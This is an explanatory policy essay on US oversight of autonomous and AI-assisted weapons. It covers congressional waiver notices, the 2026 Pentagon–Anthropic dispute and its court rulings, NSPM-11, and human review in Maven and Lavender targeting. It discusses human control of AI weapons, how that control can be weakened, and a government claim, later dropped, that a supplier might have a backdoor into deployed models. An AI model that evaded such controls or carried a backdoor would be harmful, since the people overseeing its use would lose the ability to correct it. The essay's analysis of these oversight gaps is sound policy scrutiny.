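In a June 12 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He requested answers by June 26 and had heard nothing a week after writing, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon often answers such letters, but a single senator cannot compel it to.

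### Yearly lists of weapons

A year after the first provision, Congress asked about the weapons themselves. Pentagon officials had been "tight-lipped" about which systems had gone through the senior review and with what result, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). The new law required a report by December 31, 2025, and another each year until the requirement ends on December 31, 2029. As AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* sets out, each report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that:

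- senior officials have approved under the directive, with the dates
- have received a waiver of the senior review, with the dates
- are under review
- did not win approval

The last list may be the most useful for judging the review. If it stays empty, committee members could ask whether the military services are submitting only sound designs or the reviewers are approving whatever they receive.

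The law calls for a report on "approval and deployment", but none of the four lists has to include the number or location of deployed weapons. The Pentagon need not list weapons that are exempt from the senior review, such as Phalanx. The provision does not define "lethal autonomous weapon systems", and the directive defines only the broader term "autonomous weapon system". The Pentagon could therefore argue that a weapon built to shoot down drones is not lethal and leave it out.

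The first report must cover "all relevant time periods". The Secretary also decides which periods are relevant, so the report could include every waiver since 2012.

### Written notice of each waiver

President Trump signed the FY2026 defence act on December 18, 2025. Its Section 1061 added a permanent section to title 10 of the United States Code, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for waivers issued under Department of Defense guidance* (2025). The Secretary must notify the committees in writing of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive" within 30 days after the date of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified and must contain:

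- the rationale for the waiver
- a description of the weapon or technology it covers
- its anticipated duration

The Secretary can add a classified annex if the Secretary considers one necessary.

This provision is more carefully drafted than the earlier two. It has no end date, is not limited to lethal weapons, and still applies if the Pentagon cancels Directive 3000.09 and reissues the policy under another number. The FY2024 provision names only that directive, so its duty to brief Congress on changes might not apply to a replacement.

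AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that the section also changed what the yearly reports must cover. The list of waivers must now include any waiver of a legal review under the directive, and the other lists must cover weapons that are undergoing a legal review or have failed one. The committees should therefore at least be told if the Pentagon ever interprets the 2023 directive as allowing the legal review to be waived.

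In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (2025), Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, calls Section 1061 a small but critical step. Toh notes that the section does not limit waivers but provides "a measure of transparency".

Notifying Congress can restrain officials somewhat, even when the notice arrives late. A Deputy Secretary who must give a written reason, and may have to defend it at a hearing, has cause to refuse a weak request. Members who dislike the reason can ask congressional investigators to examine the weapon, or try to use the next defence bill to cut its funding or change the waiver rule. These steps take months, though, and the president can veto a new law.

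The notice also does not have to include much of what members would need to judge the decision, such as the name of the official who requested the waiver, objections from other officials or test results. In the earlier example of the Army's loitering munition, the Secretary could send a complete notice without mentioning that the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted the weapon could recognise surrender.

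### Waivers that outlast their notice

The Army could use the same munition before anyone on the committees knows about the waiver. Suppose the Deputy Secretary grants the waiver on March 1 and expects it to last six months. The notice is due by March 31, but if the Army has already finished its tests, legal review and training, it could use the munition in the first week of March.

By September the enemy is still jamming radio links, so the Deputy Secretary lets the waiver continue. Section 1061 does not clearly require a second notice. The "anticipated duration" in the first notice was a forecast, and the waiver does not expire when the forecast proves wrong. A new waiver would require a new notice, but the directive sets no time limit that would force the Deputy Secretary to issue a new waiver. The first notice could also have given an open-ended duration, such as for as long as the jamming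 lasted.

The yearly reports only partly make up for this. The report due that December would include the waiver and its date, but would not have to show whether it was still in force. Later reports cover only the time since the previous one, so they might omit the waiver.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, propose requiring the Pentagon to update Congress whenever a waiver lasts longer than the Pentagon said it would, and regularly if a waiver has no end date. These updates would add little work if waivers are rare, and the Pentagon could still keep any waiver it needed. The committees would have a reason to ask why an urgent need had lasted for years and why the Pentagon had not put the weapon through its review in that time.

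### Nuclear weapons and missile defence

In the same years, Congress did pass two provisions about who must act when the United States uses certain weapons. One is a statement of policy in the FY2025 act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists are the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on the use of nuclear weapons.

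The provision protects the human steps that carry out a president's order, such as those of a launch crew, but does not address software that advises the president on whether to give the order. AGORA summarises it as one that "requires" positive human actions, but the statute uses "should" and creates no procedure for checking compliance. Still, it contains no waiver, and a president who automated a launch would be openly departing from a policy that Congress had put into law. The Senate's FY2027 defence bill would go further and forbid some military uses of AI in nuclear decisions.

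The FY2026 act contains a firmer rule on missile defence. According to Toh, it bars the Pentagon from buying missile interception as a subscription service and treats targeting and launch decisions as work that only federal employees or the armed forces can do. Congress was therefore willing to limit the Pentagon's choices about who controls a weapon, but its concern in this case was private companies. The armed forces could still run a missile defence system in automatic mode.

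### The comparison with covert action

Congress has much longer experience with notices of covert action, operations abroad in which the US government intends to hide its role. Under a law dating from 1974, the president must first make a "finding" that the operation is important to national security. The current rules, mostly from 1991, normally require the president to report the finding in writing to the two intelligence committees before the operation begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit the report to eight congressional leaders. A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

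Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber weapons, but the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Cyber Weapons* requires quarterly reports on legal reviews and written notice within 48 hours after the military uses an approved cyber weapon. The table compares the three kinds of notice.

| | Waiver for an autonomous weapon | Use of a cyber weapon | Covert action |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is notice due? | Within 30 days after the waiver | Within 48 hours after the use | Normally before the operation begins |
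| Who receives it? | The four defence committees | The four defence committees | The two intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances |
| What if something changes later? | No clear duty to report an extension | Each use needs its own notice | The president must report significant changes |

The covert action rules are stricter than Section 1061 because they normally require notice to Congress beforehand and also require notice of significant changes, though they do not give the committees a veto. The comparison is somewhat unequal because a finding starts an operation, while a waiver only makes a weapon available. The cyber rule would be easier for Congress to copy. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would require notice to the committees when forces had used one, which none of the three defence acts requires.

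Notifying Congress of covert action has had mixed results. In 1975 the Ford administration told congressional committees about secret aid to factions in Angola's civil war. Newspapers then reported the programme, and Congress cut off the money that winter. Members had early information and a spending bill they could use to act on it.

A notice can also be too vague to be useful. In 1984 William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), mentioned the mining of Nicaragua's harbours in a single sentence of a long Senate briefing. Barry Goldwater, who chaired the intelligence committee and generally supported the administration, was furious when he understood what the agency had done. Section 1061 requires a "description" of the weapon but doesn't say how detailed it must be, so an accurate phrase such as "loitering munition with a lost-link mode" might satisfy it.

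The worst failure came in January 1986, when President Reagan signed a finding for secret arms sales to Iran and directed Casey not to tell Congress. Members learned of the sales from press reports that November. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel then advised that the requirement of "timely" notice gave the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to notify Congress. Section 1061 is better protected against this argument because it has a fixed deadline and no exception for extraordinary circumstances.

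These cases probably make the covert action system look worse than it is, since a notice that led a president to drop a bad plan would most likely remain secret. But they show that the system depends on the executive's willingness to report. So does Section 1061, which has no penalty for a missing notice. Congress sometimes uses a stronger method, as in another part of the FY2026 act, which withholds money from the office of the Secretary of the Air Force until the administration notifies Congress of a particular decision.

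Trump objected to that condition when he signed the act. In his *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Trump (2025) also claimed constitutional authority to withhold information that could harm national security or the executive branch's internal deliberations. He listed many sections to which this applied. Section 1061 was not among them, but the word "including" before the list left room for others. Later in the statement, he accepted requirements for notice before certain military or diplomatic actions only where advance notice is "feasible". If Congress ever required notice before a waiver took effect, the administration would probably take the same position, and it could most easily call advance notice impractical when the need was urgent.

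### No waiver on the public record

By early December 2026, no notice of a waiver under Section 1061 was publicly known. No yearly report appeared to be public, although the first was due at the end of 2025. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement but did not say whether a report had been submitted. In July Basumallik and colleagues recommended watching for disclosures about waivers but gave no examples.

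This silence may mean that the Deputy Secretary has granted no waivers, which would fit the Pentagon's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The committees may also have received notices and kept them private, or the Pentagon may have failed to send them. An outsider cannot tell which is true. The silence about the yearly report is harder to explain, because the law requires one even if all four lists are empty.

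Neither law requires anyone to publish the documents. "Unclassified" means only that the contents are not official secrets. The committees could release the documents, and journalists could request them from the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, though the department can withhold some unclassified information.

Without the lists, the public has to rely on what officials choose to say. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's rule is less strict than that. Committee members with a full yearly report could check which weapons the Pentagon had approved to attack without an operator in the loop.

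## The Pentagon's push for speed and the Anthropic dispute, 2026

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the duty to report waivers became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to adopt AI much faster. His *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* was one of three memoranda the Pentagon issued that day. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, treated them as a single programme for adopting AI at wartime speed. Within two months the Pentagon was trying to expel one of its main AI suppliers for refusing to allow its models in autonomous weapons. In June the White House ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09.

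### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he told commanders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Researchers use "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

Hegseth's claim has a reasonable argument behind it. No developer has produced a perfectly aligned model, so an army that waited for one would never use AI, and soldiers can die because a useful system arrives late. But Hegseth stated the comparison as a general rule, and the risks of delay and imperfect alignment both depend heavily on the task. Someone can correct a supply report if the model drafting it misreads an instruction, but a model that chooses targets may make an error that nobody can reverse.

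Basumallik and colleagues explain that the FY2026 defence act, which Congress had just passed, requires the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks when it sets security rules for AI contractors. They expect the Pentagon to favour speed. The act also gives the department until June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems, by which time the armed forces will have used many of them for years.

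The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Its main targets seem to be rules on data sharing and software certification. Read literally, though, its waiver power also covers the senior review of autonomous weapons, because only a directive requires that review.

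Congress might not hear of such a decision. The FY2026 act requires notice of a waiver issued under Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon could argue that the board had acted under the strategy instead. That argument would be strained, and there is no public sign that anyone has tried it. But the directive lets only the Deputy Secretary waive the review, and allowing the board to do so as well would weaken that rule.

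In the strategy, Hegseth also told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported. This order, which caused more trouble, appeared in a section on "Responsible AI" subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

### What Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic makes the Claude AI models, which American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, set out the undisputed history of the company's conflict with the Pentagon in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

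Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use. While these prohibitions were in force, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

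In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. The company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its founding purpose. That objection would remain even if the models became more reliable, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that better technology would end the disagreement.

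Michael had an unusual stake in the matter because whoever holds his office takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons and can request a waiver of that review.

Michael later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had discussed exceptions to their two limits at a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to get one. This would have amounted to a waiver granted by a private company instead of the Deputy Secretary. It is the most troubling fact in the government's favor, since an officer in the middle of an operation can hardly wait for a supplier's permission. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

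An Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation added to the mistrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed summary of the later appeal ruling, connects the question to news reports about the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

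### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

He said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier as a danger to its systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later observed that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security.

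The Pentagon denied that it wanted the uses Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Human involvement" is a low standard, because a commander who launches a munition that selects its own targets is involved. Parnell's statement therefore did not rule out using Claude in such a munition, which Anthropic's limit would have prohibited.

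Amodei refused on February 26, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and that departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

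Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on a four-page memorandum that Michael had completed the day before. In it, Michael described Anthropic as a hostile company that might disable or alter its model during a war. He also wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

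One of the laws Hegseth used requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to notify congressional committees. He sent the letters, but Judge Lin noted that they did not describe what other measures the department had considered. Members therefore learned of the decision without the information they needed to judge whether it was necessary. Notices of autonomous-weapon waivers could easily have the same weakness.

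### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It soon published excerpts of the contract, but not the full text. OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but had found safeguards against both that the Pentagon would accept.

The published terms allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. They bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language in early March against intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

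The clause on weapons is narrow because American law contains no general requirement of human control over weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the United States has insisted is different from human control. The senior review could be read as a form of human control, but a stricter reader could conclude that the prohibition almost never applies.

OpenAI relied on two other protections. It would provide its models only through the cloud, with its own safeguards and cleared staff involved. A model that runs in a distant data centre cannot guide a munition that has lost its radio link, though it could still direct a group of drones while their links worked. OpenAI also said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so a later, looser directive would not weaken it. If that reading is right, OpenAI's terms could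 preserve parts of the 2023 directive even if the Pentagon dropped them. The Pentagon has not published its own reading.

In a message to his staff that later became public, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and outsiders cannot fully check either company's account without seeing the whole contract.

### Why "lawful" settles little

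An "all lawful uses" clause restricts the Pentagon only as much as the law does. For autonomous weapons, three kinds of rule might limit what it can do with a supplier's model.

The law of war sets no minimum level of human involvement. American statutes require reports on autonomous weapons but do not require a person to approve each attack. Bills in Congress such as the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) have since proposed limits. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a rule on human judgment, but it is only department policy, so departing from it is not necessarily illegal.

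Suppose a contractor wants to use Claude to develop targeting software for the Army's hypothetical loitering munition, which hunts people after it loses its link. The contractor would need Anthropic's consent under the company's terms, but not under an "all lawful uses" clause. The Army would still need a legal review, and either the senior review or a waiver. The clause adds nothing to those safeguards, so a supplier that accepts it in effect agrees to whatever the Pentagon decides to allow.

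The word "lawful" sets more limits on surveillance, because the Fourth Amendment restricts searches and a federal statute governs wiretaps for foreign intelligence. Amodei objected that these rules leave gaps. For example, the government can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, and AI makes it practical to combine them into a detailed picture of millions of people.

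The "all lawful uses" clause still has some merit. It leaves the limits to public law, where many of Anthropic's supporters would also like to see them. If Congress passed a human control requirement, every contract with the clause would reflect it immediately, without negotiation with suppliers. But the Pentagon demanded the clause before Congress had passed such a law.

### Two courts and two statutes

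Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. One, section 3252 of title 10, grew out of a 2010 concern about attacks on military computer networks. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under it.

On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a conflict. The final rulings reached opposite results.

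| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Result | For Anthropic on almost every claim | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | Any person |
| What the person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
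| Free speech | The government punished the company for its criticism | The Pentagon acted because the company refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, as nothing showed the matter was urgent | Permissible, given the need to move quickly |

Judge Lin focused on whether Anthropic could sabotage anything. The government first claimed that the company might have a "backdoor" into deployed models, but later dropped the claim. Claude does not change once the Pentagon has installed it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose these penalties.

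The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, took a broader view of the risk. They reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use models "trapped in amber". They accepted that the company meant well, but held that the test under the 2018 Act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that Congress had aimed the law at deceptive, intentionally subversive acts. Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think it covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licensing terms into grounds for exclusion.

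Much of the conflict between the two rulings comes from the wording of the statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, which the statutes cannot explain. The majority's account fits the negotiations, in which the contract term was the sticking point. It fits less well with Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which went far beyond ending a contract, or with his public complaint about the company's "arrogance". The point about retraining is correct, but it applies to every company that supplies AI models and seems a better argument for testing each version than for excluding one developer.

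On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

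The litigation concerns what the government may do to a company that refuses its demands. Neither court ruled on whether the Pentagon may let an AI model choose whom to kill.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth made his public case on democratic grounds, writing that the commander in chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". MeriTalk reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche made the same argument after the April ruling, saying that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon.

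Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a company can change its limits when its owners or finances change. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned think tank America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that commanders cannot plan confidently around an essential system if its supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

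Anthropic can answer that it never claimed authority over the armed forces. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. A manufacturer that knows how its product fails has good reason to rule out uses it considers unsafe. A democratic government also normally gets what it wants from private companies by agreement, and it needs a law that allows it to compel them.

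The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. They disagree about cases where a company wants to sell with conditions, and about what the government may do if it rejects those conditions.

The power those conditions give a supplier depends on the Pentagon's alternatives. If several companies offer comparable models, as Hegseth told Amodei they did, one company's refusal delays the Pentagon and costs it some money but doesn't prevent it from acting. If only one model were good enough, or all the leading developers adopted the same limits, the developers would effectively be making defence policy. The government's argument is therefore strongest in a situation that Hegseth said did not exist. Penalties also make suppliers less free to refuse. Judge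 Henderson pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would know it could face the same designation if it rejected the Secretary's demands.

Limits set by a supplier are also a poor substitute for a public rule, even for people who agree with those limits. They last only until the contract changes, and Anthropic gave up most of its own during the negotiations. Congress is elected as well, and during the dispute it had not voted for either Anthropic's limits or the Pentagon's demand to remove them.

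### Memorandum 11

On June 5, Trump turned the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. In NSPM-11, the White House told them to use "contractual clauses or other means" to stop companies from blocking AI systems that American forces depend on, or from materially modifying them without the government's knowledge and approval.

Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), another law firm's guide, interprets the memorandum's rule on ending contracts as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is less definite, because it refers to a company's "capability to prevent use", and Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company had no technical means to enforce. But a company that can sue or end a contract over a forbidden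 use has some capability to prevent it, so the law firm's reading is plausible.

Other parts of the memorandum reduce the government's dependence on any one supplier. Agencies had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. This is a less coercive response to the Anthropic dispute, because a government with several good suppliers can buy from another one.

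Commentators disagreed about the memorandum's direction. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* emphasised new restrictions, such as a ban on using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Like the contract clause, the ban adds little to the laws it refers to.

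On weapons, the memorandum places responsibility on commanders and agency heads, which keeps accountability inside the chain of command and away from outside regulators. Nguyen and Horowitz assess this approach in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it.

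### The revision of Directive 3000.09

The update that NSPM-11 ordered was due by September 3, 2026, but no updated text appears to be public as of early December. There is therefore no basis for saying that the Pentagon has changed the human-judgment standard, the senior review or the waiver.

The Pentagon may simply be late. The memorandum creates no legally enforceable rights, so nobody can sue to make the department meet the deadline. Or officials may have signed a new version without releasing it, although both earlier versions were public. The White House ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, which could contain some guidance on autonomous weapons. The defence committees of Congress should know more than the public. If Hegseth had met the deadline, the Pentagon would have had to brief them on the changes by October 3.

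The memorandum gives only general instructions for the update. The table lists them alongside the three most important parts of the 2023 directive and the changes that would matter in any new version.

| 2023 directive | Relevant instruction in NSPM-11 | Changes to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | AI systems must respect the chain of command and be "controllable" | A definition of "appropriate", or a standard that requires only an accountable commander |
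| Three senior officials approve a weapon at two stages | Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" | Fewer officials or stages, or more exempt weapons |
| The Deputy Secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need" | None | A time limit, a definition of "urgent", or a lower-ranking official who can grant waivers |

The instruction on control could make the directive stricter. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct the Army's hypothetical munition once its link fails, so that definition, applied literally, would rule it out. But officials could cite the words "as needed" to argue that a timer or a geographic boundary is enough.

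The instruction to remove barriers could have the opposite effect, and it worried Senator Ruben Gallego more. In his June letter, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

The Pentagon could also combine the two approaches, keeping the sentence on human judgment word for word while reducing the number of reviewers or widening the exemptions. Officials could then truthfully say that the standard had not changed, although fewer people outside the service that wanted the weapon would check whether it complied. NSPM-11 also requires a yearly review, which makes such gradual changes easier because each would look small compared with the previous version.

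Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been organising its forces around these weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on December 2 that officials had set deadlines for a command Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. The 2023 directive still applies to any weapon the command wants to field, unless the Pentagon has replaced it without publishing the new one.

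## Human review of AI-assisted targeting, 2019 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but the best-documented American use of AI in combat is software that proposes targets for people to approve. Because people approve the targets, the resulting strikes would meet nearly any human control requirement. How much protection this review provides depends on what information reviewers have that the software lacks, and on whether they have the time and inclination to overrule it.

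### How Maven feeds a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. In 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's part in it, as Baker (2026) recalls in *Kill Chain*, and Google did not renew the contract. Palantir, an American data company, makes the current version, the Maven Smart System. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) traces Maven's use in targeting back to at least 2019 and the operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State. In March 2026, the Pentagon made the system a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding, according to Hudson (2026) in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*.

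Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intelligence reports. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how officers use it. Maven can suggest targets, and a language model such as Claude scans and summarises documents. Maven also helps officers rank the targets and work out the fuel and munitions for each attack. They plan the strike by clicking and dragging in a single program, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. Maven then helps pass the plan up the chain of command for approval, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

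Human checks depend on the type of target. Analysts choose fixed sites, such as military bases, in advance, often years before a war. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps the list of these targets, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems wrong, they can ask for a computer-vision program to compare recent satellite images with older ones.

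A mobile missile launcher can't go through all of these checks. Its location may be useful for only a few minutes, so people have to do most of the review after the software detects it. Albergotti writes that the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets.

Maven also reduces the number of people involved in targeting. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had needed more than 2,000 support staff. A smaller staff leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake, although many of those 2,000 were presumably moving data, not checking targets.

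In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its score fell to 30 per cent in snow. Air Force Times attributes similar figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Writers were still quoting these scores in 2026, but image recognition has improved greatly since the tests, so the scores are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran. The tests also measured object recognition, which is a different skill from knowing that a building is no longer a barracks.

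### Lavender

Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza started the public argument about how long reviewers spend on each target. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although a sample had shown that the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If both figures are right, the system had wrongly marked roughly 3,700 people.

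The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also consider the account of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were prepared to accept. A system that produces scores needs a cutoff, and a commander who lowers it gets more names. On this view, people were in control and chose to accept more risk of error.

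Human commanders also set the limits on civilian deaths. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Common Dreams, Israeli officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each airstrike in the first days of the war. The time reviewers spent on each name remains in dispute, but even a careful reviewer would have had to work under that limit.

### The pace of the Iran strikes

American forces used Maven on a much larger scale when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI let officers analyse large volumes of data in seconds but that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding 2026, *AI at war in Iran*).

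Most of the published target totals come from the armed forces and the White House. They reported more than 13,000 targets in the US campaign during the first 38 days of the war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. A commentary in Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, gives more than 4,000 targets in the Israeli campaign over roughly the same period, for a combined total of about 17,000.

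In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave a sworn statement in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer said xAI's Grok model had contributed to workflows in Maven that forces used to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising documents to proposing targets.

The average interval in the table is the length of each period divided by its number of targets or strikes.

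| Period | Forces | Targets or strikes | Average interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | United States | Over 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | Just Security |
| 96 hours | United States | 2,000 targets | 2 minutes 53 seconds | Just Security |
| First 11 days | United States | 5,500 strikes | 2 minutes 53 seconds | Harding |
| First 38 days | United States | Over 13,000 targets | 4 minutes 13 seconds | Arms Control Association |
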